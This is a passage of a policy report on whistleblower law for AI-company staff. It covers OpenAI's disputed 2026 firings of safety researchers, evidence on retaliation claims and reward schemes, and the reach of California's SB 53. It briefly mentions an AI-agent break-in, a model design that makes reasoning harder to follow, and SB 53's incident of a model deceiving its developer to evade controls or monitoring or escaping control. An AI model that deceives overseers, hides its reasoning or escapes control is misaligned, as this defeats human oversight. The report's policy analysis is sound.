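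Chance is a poor explanation for such a large gap. If the company had chosen nine people at random, five or more of them would have been critics less than 1 per cent of the time. But the groups are small, so the result depends on only a few people. If the company had fired three critics instead of five, an outcome at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

If the company had fired critics at the same rate as the other rule-breakers, it would have fired one of the eight instead of five. So about four of the five dismissals seem to be due to something that distinguishes the critics from the others. That could be their criticism, but it could also be the seriousness of what they did. Suppose that exactly nine of the 40 had also sent the documents to someone outside the company, and that the company fired those nine. It would then have treated critics and non-critics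 identically, and the whole gap in firing rates would come from their conduct.

That would be a good defence unless the company disliked its critics because of the outsiders they shared documents with. If the five critics sent their documents to safety auditors and the other four sent theirs to a competitor, someone at the company decided to call all nine breaches equally serious, and a court would want to know who decided that and when.

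A comparison can also hide unfairness, because the 40 are only the people the company caught. Imagine that 168 employees broke the rule, eight critics and 160 others, and that the security team searched every critic's devices but only some of the others'. It caught all eight critics and 32 of the others, and the company fired a quarter of those caught in each group, which was two critics and eight others. The firing rates are equal among those caught, but a critic who broke the rule had a 25 per cent chance of losing her job, while anyone else who broke it had a 5 per cent chance. An insider's lawyer should therefore ask whom the company searched as well as whom it fired.

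### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

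On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, and a design technique that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI then set out to find the source of the leak, according to Free Press Journal's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Its security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

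OpenAI has consistently said that it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and breaking its trust. On 9 October it said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not say what they were.

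Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They deny being the source for The Information's article and argue that it damaged their work. They believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs when dealing with outsiders. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies in real time. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

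Each of them also described the reason the company gave. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The quote appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics of the company. Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

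The weakest part of a legal claim is probably showing that the employee's report was legally protected. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that covers disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. If no such law exists, Balesni could prove that OpenAI told him everything he says it did and still have no retaliation claim. An employer may also lawfully fire people it suspects of leaking to the press, even if its suspicion is wrong, unless some other law or contract forbids it.

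The researchers would therefore need to point to something they had told OpenAI itself or the government. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they campaigned inside the company to keep its models open to scrutiny. That might count if they said that OpenAI was breaking a law, or if their warnings met the narrower terms of SB 53, a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October, 20 House Democrats said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If either employee was Korbak, Balesni or Wang, a retaliation claim would have a much stronger basis.

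OpenAI is unlikely to deny knowing its researchers' views, and dismissal is clearly a harm. The evidence is mixed on whether those views led to the firings. A leak of model designs is serious for any AI company, and it gave OpenAI a reason to investigate that did not depend on the three researchers' views on safety. Open dissent was also common there. The researchers themselves mention that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so the company probably did not fire people merely for wanting more caution.

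However, Korbak's account contradicts the company's. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*, but Korbak says the company told him verbally that METR was the reason. A court that believed him would treat this as a shifting explanation, but he has no document to prove it. The timing also looks awkward for OpenAI. Altman had publicly endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September, and on 29 September OpenAI signed a White House accord committing it to work with an outside auditor. Koch and his co-authors conclude that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. This goes further than the evidence, because a company can welcome auditors and still decide which documents they see.

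The disappearing messages hurt both sides. An investigator who finds that the setting was on will wonder what the messages said, though many people use it for ordinary privacy. The setting also deleted what could have cleared the researchers if they had shared nothing secret. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Both statements could be true if the two sides disagree about what counts as confidential.

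Several facts would help greatly in deciding the case. The most important is exactly what the researchers shared and with whom, which Greenblatt and METR could help to establish. OpenAI's written policy on outside contacts, as it stood on the days in question, would show whether the rules were "clear" or OpenAI was still inventing them. The file that opened the investigation would show whether the security team was looking for a leaker or already had these three people in mind. OpenAI could also say how many other employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers and whether it asked them to unlock their phones. Wang's case is the easiest to check, because the IT department should have a record of her request and the mail system should show what she opened. If those records support her, firing her for one accidental click looks so harsh that a court would want to hear another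 reason, but OpenAI's decision looks ordinary if they show that she read the executive's email for weeks.

The House Democrats asked for some of this in a letter led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Its 11 sets of questions to OpenAI included what the three researchers had shared, why that was a firing offence and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is a reasonable suspicion but assumes part of what the answers would settle. They wanted a reply by 13 November. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public by early December.

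Some of the records may survive, because Republican state attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in before the firings. They told it to preserve its records and demanded that it take no action against staff for protected whistleblowing, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The request would probably cover messages between OpenAI and METR about the incident.

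### The executive fired in January 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, and the reason is disputed. Weeks earlier, she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a US radio station.

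She warned her own employer, and one of her warnings was about child exploitation, a serious crime. If she said that weak safeguards would make OpenAI break the law, she may have a clearer protected report than the three researchers do. It also helps her case that OpenAI dismissed her soon after she objected. However, the reason OpenAI gave has no obvious connection with product safety, and the company could not simply ignore it. The law protects people who complain of sex discrimination as well as whistleblowers, so OpenAI may have had two protected complaints to handle, one made by the executive and one about her.

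The date of the man's complaint would probably be the most useful evidence. If he complained before she objected to the launch, and OpenAI was already looking into it, the company's account would be much more believable. If he complained afterwards, it would matter whether he worked on adult mode or reported to someone who did, and whether anyone had encouraged him to come forward. A court would also want to know who investigated, whether they heard her side, and whether OpenAI had fired other managers after similar findings.

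## Weighing which legal protections have changed outcomes

Whether whistleblower laws work depends on what people want from them. A law can bring in more reports, reduce wrongdoing, help whistleblowers win retaliation claims, or preserve their careers and reputations, and it can easily do one of these without the others. If the engineer in Case A tells a regulator about the break-in, and the company pays a fine and tightens control of its agents, the public is safer, but she may still lose her retaliation claim and never work in AI again.

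Nearly all the evidence comes from fraud, tax and workplace safety. It is strongest on reports and weakest on reputations.

### How often whistleblowers win

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that investigates such complaints under 25 laws. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision from the law's first three years. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided, or 3.6 per cent. The department's administrative law judges, who can hear a case afresh, found for the employee in 6 of 93, or 6.5 per cent.

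About two-thirds of the claims that OSHA rejected, and 95 per cent of those that the judges rejected, failed on a legal requirement before anyone considered why the employer had punished the employee. Some employees worked for private subsidiaries or contractors, which the judges thought the law didn't cover. A third of those who lost before the judges had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. When the judges considered why the employer had acted, employees won 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent at OSHA. Moberly thinks OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof that favours employees. He may well be right, but the judges found for only six employees in all, so their figure can come from only about nine cases.

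The Center for Public Integrity (2010), a news organisation, counted 25 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims upheld and 1,066 dismissed by the end of June 2010. Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days that summer, but employees have done no better since. From fiscal year 2018 to fiscal year 2023, OSHA upheld nine of these claims and dismissed 466. As of May 2026, OSHA's website had no later figures.

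The agency also has fewer people to do the work. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. It took on 3,352 complaints in 2025, about 11 per cent more than its yearly average from 2018 to 2023. A budget proposal would move 38 of the 114 to a new office, which would handle every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety.

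Whistleblowers in other countries mostly lose too. In *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, Feinstein, Devine and colleagues (2021) searched for retaliation rulings in 37 countries that had passed national whistleblower laws before 2018. They worked for the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers. They found no published decisions in 22 of the countries. In the other 15, whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases that a court or tribunal decided on the merits, or 21 per cent.

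Some countries differed from that average in unexpected ways. The researchers scored each law against 20 good practices. US laws met 16, tying for the top score, but under 10 per cent of American whistleblowers won in the year studied. Norway's law met one, and the only Norwegian case ended in a win. Serbian whistleblowers won 12 of 15 cases, while those in Japan won one of 22. Most countries had too few cases to show whether a better-drafted law helps. The count also stopped in 2019, two years before the deadline for member states to put the EU whistleblower directive into national law, so it can't be used to judge the directive.

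The success rate of British whistleblowing claims depends heavily on which claims are counted. Feinstein and colleagues found that whistleblowers in England, Scotland and Wales won 31 of 224 cases in one year, or 13.8 per cent. The barrister Joseph England examined a much lower figure in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023). The 3 per cent is low largely because it is a share of all claims, including the many that no tribunal hears. He concluded that about a quarter of the claims that go to trial succeed, and that about two-thirds of all claims settle, if most withdrawn claims count as settlements.

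More recently Halborns, a British employment law firm, reported that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. If those 519 include settled and withdrawn claims, the old rate of 3 per cent would have produced about 16 wins, so chance is very unlikely to explain the absence of any. Claims may have become weaker, as the firm suggests, or the tribunals may have changed how they record results. The tribunals are certainly overloaded. Those in England and Wales had 68,192 open cases in January 2026, almost 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

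### Why raw win rates mislead

Settlements are the main difficulty in interpreting win rates. Employers have most reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, which leaves the weaker ones for a tribunal. Suppose 100 people file retaliation claims, 30 of them strong and 70 weak. Employers settle 25 of the strong claims, and 15 of the weak ones to save on legal fees. A tribunal hears the other 60 and upholds four of the five strong claims and none of the weak ones. The published win rate is 7 per cent, though 29 of the 30 people with strong claims either settled or won. A tribunal that wrongly rejected dozens of strong claims could also produce a 7 per cent win rate.

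The American success rate is much higher if settlements are counted. OSHA recorded 803 outcomes for Sarbanes-Oxley claims over the six years. Nine were findings for the employee and 156 were settlements, so about one in five employees won or settled. Another 89 claims moved to federal court, which the law allows when the Labor Department takes too long. Trevor Murray took that route against UBS, so the jury's verdict in his favour would not appear as a win in figures like these. Across all the laws it enforces, OSHA recorded 3,649 outcomes in 2023, including 23 upheld claims and 868 settlements.

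A settlement may not be much of a victory, though. *Retaliation Claim Investigations and Settlement Agreements*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes payments from about $1,800 to $525,000 in retaliation settlements at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The smaller sum would barely cover a few hours of a lawyer's time. Settlements are also hard to count. For 2019 to 2023, the GAO found that one agency's data showed 90 settlements reached through its process, while another agency's data showed 30.

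Weak claims lower the win rate as well, and corporate defence lawyers blame them for the results under Sarbanes-Oxley. A well-known law will probably attract more claims that don't meet the legal test. Employees also tend to lose other kinds of claims. Moberly compared his results with those of the federal agency that handles job discrimination, which found for the employee in 6 per cent of the race cases it decided. In federal court, employees won 13 per cent of employment cases, while plaintiffs in injury and contract cases won 62 per cent. So whistleblowers' win rate may be low largely because they are employees.

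Win rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a law is good, but they are more useful to an insider deciding whether to rely on it. If her employer won't settle, she will probably lose.

### Do protection and rewards bring in more reports?

People keep quiet for several reasons. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, doubt that anyone will investigate, or fear retaliation. Protection from retaliation addresses only that fear, so it helps to know how much the fear keeps people quiet.

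Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used increases in unemployment benefits to test whether fear of losing a job keeps employees quiet. A large increase makes losing a job less costly, but it doesn't change whistleblower law or make workplaces more dangerous. After such increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had kept people quiet.

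An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 per cent. No real law does that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what job protection could achieve in those workplaces. AI researchers may respond differently, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage for some months, while a researcher may hold unvested shares worth more than several years' earnings.

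Financial rewards give insiders another reason to report. The best-studied scheme is the False Claims Act, a US law from 1863 that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the suit succeeds, she receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the department joined, or 25 to 30 per cent if it did not.

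The effect of rewards for whistleblowers is hard to measure because places and industries that offer them differ in other ways from those that don't. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck and his colleagues, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies, and 14 per cent elsewhere. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019), a survey of the research, cites this gap as evidence that rewards help. Rewards may well help, but employees may also expose more fraud in health care because it is easier to see there. Billing the government for nonexistent patients, for example, leaves records that many hospital staff can see.

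*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a cleaner comparison. It reports that three federal appeals court rulings between 1994 and 2007 made these lawsuits more lucrative. One weakened the government's power to block a settlement between a whistleblower and a company, another let damages exceed the amount in the original complaint, and the third allowed penalties far larger than the damage. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare the change in those courts with the change everywhere else over the same years. For example, if filings rose by 10 per cent in the affected courts and by 3 per cent in the others, this method would attribute about 7 percentage points of the increase to the ruling.

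One study examined 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Courts received 6.9 per cent more suits after rulings that made rewards more generous. Filings in other courts did not fall, which suggests that the increase did not come from whistleblowers, who can sometimes choose where to sue, moving their cases to the more generous courts. This is good evidence that bigger rewards bring in somewhat more reports. But everyone in the study could already earn a reward, so it can't show how many more people would report if a law introduced rewards to an industry that had none.

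### Do they reduce wrongdoing?

A report helps the public if it stops the wrongdoing or discourages others from doing the same. Whistleblowers seem to help investigators. Call and colleagues compared enforcement actions over false company accounts with and without a whistleblower. Compliance Week reports that penalties were 30 per cent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when whistleblowers had helped. These cases predate the large rewards that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has offered since 2011. However, the researchers found only a correlation, and employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier punishment anyway.

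Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count frauds that never happened. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes how Heemin Lee of Baruch College studied it. Some US states have their own false claims laws, and a company can become subject to one when that state's pension fund buys its shares. Lee could therefore compare the same company before and after the purchase, even if it had no other connection with the state. She estimated that exposure to these laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. The SEC's programme had a similar effect on companies that the state laws did not already cover.

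Lee measured fraud with models that detect warning signs in published accounts, such as inflated sales, so a company that learned to hide those signs would also look more honest. But auditors' fees fell by about 5 per cent after companies became subject to the state laws. Auditors may have charged less because they thought those clients were less risky, which would support her result.

Larger estimates come from health care. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) describes a study by Jetson Leder-Luis of four whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the type of treatment at issue in each lawsuit with spending on similar treatments that no whistleblower had challenged. The suits appear to have saved more than $18 billion in their first five years, on average 6.7 times what the companies paid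 to settle. He chose large, successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves much less.

Deterrence doesn't always seem to require large payments. Israel's tax authority opened a hotline with rewards in 2013 and advertised it heavily. According to Spagnolo and Nyreröd, tax collections rose in industries with a high risk of evasion, though the authority paid only two rewards that year. They also describe a study by Jaron Wilde of companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley between 2003 and 2010. The companies then became less likely to misreport their finances, and the improvement lasted at least two years. This happened even though many of the employees presumably lost their cases, since OSHA dismissed nearly all the claims it decided in that period.

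These studies would be hard to repeat for AI. Lee needed published accounts and Leder-Luis needed Medicare bills, but no comparable record exists of the AI-agent break-ins that companies have kept quiet about.

### What happened to the whistleblowers

Dey and colleagues also used mainly public records to trace what became of up to 1,168 employees who had filed these lawsuits. In their own accounts, written for the lawsuits, 37 per cent of those who had first complained inside the company said it fired them, and 20 per cent reported no retaliation.

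Their later careers were better than the grim surveys of whistleblowers would suggest. The researchers found 89 of them on a professional networking site. They had taken 1.1 years on average to find another job. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52 per cent, and worse for 10 per cent. Another 21 per cent went to work for themselves, which could mean that they ran a successful consultancy or that they couldn't get hired. People who never recovered may also be less likely to keep an online profile. Senior managers seem to have fared worst at first, since none of them moved to an equal or better job, but there were only six.

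To measure lost income, the researchers matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of about the same age who had held similar jobs at the same company. They couldn't see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. By that measure, the whistleblowers ended up with incomes 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than their colleagues', or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The measure would miss even a large pay cut if the person kept her house. The whistleblowers were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce or go bankrupt, but they were more likely to have debts enforced against them, especially in the first year.

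The study compares these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, averaged over everyone who sued, including those who got nothing. About 18.5 per cent of the suits settled, for $3.8 million on average, and whistleblowers received about 20 per cent. Multiplying the three gives $140,600. On these figures, someone whose case settled would get about $760,000, but most whistleblowers got nothing. Those who were paid waited four years on average. The result depends heavily on which cases are included. Among the employees' lawsuits whose documents the researchers could read, the average settlement was about $15 million.

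Dey and colleagues conclude that the reward roughly makes up for the financial loss, which is fair as an average. An employee who earned $75,000 a year, spent 1.1 years out of work and then earned $6,500 less a year for ten years would lose about $148,000, not counting unemployment benefits or legal fees. But a few large payments don't make up for other people's losses, and an insider can't know in advance whether her case will pay.

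### A worked example with $2 million at stake

In a hypothetical case, an AI researcher would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares if her company fired her. If she reports a danger to the government, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company fires her, so her expected loss is $1 million. The probability is invented, and the example leaves out her salary, her legal fees and the years she might wait.

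First suppose she lives under a reinstatement law, which gives fired whistleblowers back their jobs and lost pay if they win. If the company fires her, she has a 5 per cent chance of recovering the full $2 million, a 25 per cent chance of settling for $400,000 and a 70 per cent chance of getting nothing. On average, she would recover $200,000. Since there is only a 50 per cent chance that the company fires her, the law is worth $100,000 to her when she decides whether to report.

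Suppose instead that she is covered by a reward law. Her report has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $20 million fine, and she would receive 20 per cent of it. Her expected reward is $400,000, whether or not the company fires her.

| Law | Chance that the company fires her | Expected loss of shares | Expected payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement law | 50% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | –$900,000 |
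| Reward law | 50% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | –$600,000 |
| Reinstatement law that deters some firings | 20% | $400,000 | $40,000 | –$360,000 |

The reward law pays four times as much on average, but she still expects to lose $600,000 by reporting. She would break even only if the fine reached $50 million. She also has a 90 per cent chance of receiving no reward, whereas under the reinstatement law her chance of getting nothing if the company fires her is 70 per cent. Someone with a mortgage might sensibly prefer the reinstatement law, even though it pays less on average.

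Rewards also depend on the government collecting money. If the law capped the fine at $1 million, her expected reward would fall to $20,000. If she warned about a model that had not yet harmed anyone, or that broke no rule, there might be no fine to share. This is a serious limitation in AI, where the most valuable warnings may come before anything has gone wrong.

In the last row, the reinstatement law deters the company enough to cut the chance of a firing from 50 to 20 per cent. This helps her more than the reward does, though she is no more likely to win a claim than before. A law can therefore be very useful even if workers win few of the claims they bring, because a firing that never happens produces no claim. Whether real laws deter employers this much is an open question.

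A clear advantage of rewards is that an insider whose employer has discredited her can collect one without proving why the company fired her, because the reward depends on whether her information led to a penalty. Spagnolo and Nyreröd note that the reason for a firing is often hard to prove in court.

### Objections to paying for reports

Critics worry that rewards encourage false or trivial reports, which waste officials' time and harm innocent companies. In an early version of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) acknowledged that the low settlement rate, about 30 per cent in the cases they examined, raises this concern. Some of the cases that did not settle were surely weak, though others may have been true but hard to prove.

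But the extra lawsuits that followed the three court rulings don't seem to have been weaker than usual. Dey and colleagues found that, in the affected courts, the Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, and the share of suits that settled rose by about 3 per cent. If larger rewards had mostly attracted people with weak claims hoping for a payout, officials would probably have dismissed more cases quickly. The study did not measure how much false accusations harmed the companies, which might care a great deal about them even if they were rare.

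Sorting through the reports appears to cost governments fairly little. Spagnolo and Nyreröd estimate that the SEC's whistleblower office spent about $2,263 on each tip it received up to 2018, against an average of $60,498 in penalties per tip. The calculation is rough because it counts only the office's salaries as costs, draws much of the penalty money from a few huge cases, and includes penalties that the SEC might have imposed anyway. They estimate, however, that the office would still pay for itself if 90 per cent of the penalties would have been imposed without it.

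A second worry is that employees who hope for a reward will go straight to the government. Employers have good reason to object, because a company that learns of a fault in its model can often fix it within hours, while a regulator may need weeks just to understand it. Dey and colleagues tested this worry too, and found that the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall when rewards rose. Their estimate rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points.

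But only about half of the whistleblowers had told the company first. Heese and colleagues found that people at poorly governed companies were less likely to do so, and that those companies were less likely to investigate. Employees who had complained internally said that the company ignored the problem in 60 per cent of cases and opened an investigation in 6 per cent. These figures make companies look worse than they are, because complaints that managers handle properly rarely become lawsuits.

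The objection about motives matters most for an insider's credibility. A witness who stands to gain $4 million has a reason to exaggerate, and a company's lawyer will say so. When the US considered rewards for reporting price-fixing cartels about 15 years ago, officials' main concern seemed to be that the money would make whistleblowers less credible as witnesses, according to Nyreröd and Spagnolo. The economists suggest paying the first cartel member to come forward and having a second, who gets no reward, testify in court. That could work for a cartel because it always has several members. The engineer in Case A may be the only person willing to talk, so the agent's logs are probably the best substitute for a second witness.

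Reward laws don't require pure motives. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed tax evasion, received $104 million from the US tax authority even though he had gone to prison for his own part in it. The authority could use his information whatever it thought of him. A warning that a model is dangerous usually depends more on the insider's judgement, so a payment does more damage to her credibility. She can decline to apply for a reward, but her employer can still suggest that she hoped for one.

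The EU has mostly avoided this problem by relying on protection. Its 2019 directive doesn't require member states to pay whistleblowers. Nyreröd and Spagnolo doubted in 2021 that the directive would do much to improve enforcement of EU law. Their scepticism fits the American evidence that money brings in more reports, but it was a forecast, made before most member states had applied the directive.

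### Damage to credibility

None of these studies measured whether people believed the whistleblower. Dey and colleagues checked for divorces, debts and traffic violations, but public records don't show whether a regulator stopped returning someone's calls. Her next job is a poor measure of this, since a company in another industry may hire her without having heard the rumours. The outcome of a retaliation claim isn't much better, because an employer can settle without withdrawing anything it said about her. Claims can also be slow. Murray's case has lasted thirteen years so far, and a victory after that long would come too late to affect how officials treat a whistleblower's report.

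The secrecy of False Claims Act lawsuits might protect a whistleblower's credibility better than the money does. A suit usually stays sealed for about two years while the Justice Department investigates, so officials can examine the evidence before the company formally learns of it. The protection is incomplete because a demand for documents can alert the company, and managers may easily guess who sued if the whistleblower has already complained to them. Dey and colleagues didn't test whether the seal made officials more likely to believe whistleblowers.

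Researchers could measure some of this by pairing similar tips, one from an employee whose company had already accused her of misconduct and one from an employee who had not been accused, and comparing how soon officials asked for documents. The agencies would need to have kept a dated record of everything the company told them about the accused employee.

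## Checking which laws cover an AI company's employee

No single American law protects people who report dangers from AI. An engineer at an AI company has to look for protection in several laws, most of them written with other industries in mind. Her protection can depend on which state she works in, whether her employer is publicly traded, and whom she tells first.

Five questions settle most cases: whether the law covers the employee, whether it covers what she is reporting, whether it covers the person she tells, whether it protects her when her employer only suspects that she is about to report, and what she gets if she wins. The fourth question matters most for preemptive discrediting, because an employer who acts early enough is punishing someone who hasn't reported anything yet. The table gives short answers for the main laws in force in December 2026.

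| Law | Who | Subjects | Recipients | If only suspected of planning to report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Protected | Lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000, interim relief |
| California, SB 53 | Some safety staff at developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Not mentioned | Damages, legal fees, interim relief |
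| US, Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and of some contractors | Fraud, violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, internal investigators | Unclear | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| US, Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC, in writing | Not protected | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violations of law, dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, then public bodies | Protected if she threatened to report | Reinstatement, back pay, punitive damages |
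| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Unclear | Set by each country, with interim relief |

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry and lets them report anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a statute or regulation. An employer may not retaliate because it believes that an employee "disclosed or may disclose" such information (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). If a company finds a draft letter to a regulator on an engineer's laptop and fires her over it, the company can't defend itself by pointing out that she never sent the letter.

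Californian courts have read the section generously. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a report is protected even if the employer already knew about the problem, according to Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Broadens Whistleblower Protections* (2023). This matters in AI companies, where a security team has often seen the logs that an employee complains about. An employee who is wrong about the law may also have a claim. *What Happens with False Whistleblower Claims?* (Young, 2026) describes a recent appeal on this point, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*.

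The section has two large gaps for AI workers. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for faults in their models by attacking them. It also doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company could call almost anything in an agent's logs a trade secret. A 2016 federal law shields people from trade secret lawsuits if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity doesn't protect them from being fired.

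### Which employees and dangers SB 53 reaches

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably passed that threshold since. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so an employee may not know whether the law applies to her company.

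Its whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* list four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
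- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

It is unclear exactly which employees this covers. A narrow reading might include only the team that works on catastrophic risk, but a broader one could include anyone in information security, because they address the risk that somebody will steal the model weights. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer has to guess whether she is covered before she reports.

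A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across smaller incidents, and a cyberattack directed by a human criminal, however many people it might kill.

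The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate. The text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, forbids retaliation "for disclosing" but has no equivalent of "may disclose" to protect an employee who has not yet reported. So a company that fires a safety researcher the day before she reports a danger that breaks no law could argue that she had disclosed nothing.

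The law is stronger on procedure. It uses the contributing-factor test, and a judge can grant interim relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether her treatment will frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting process and update the reporter every month. They must also tell their directors and officers about the reports every quarter, except that a director or officer accused in a report isn't told about it. The process may not keep reporters anonymous, because few people can use it and the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify those who did.

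For most employees, SB 53's largest benefit is indirect. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its published promises may therefore be breaking the law, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5.

### How late amendments narrowed the law

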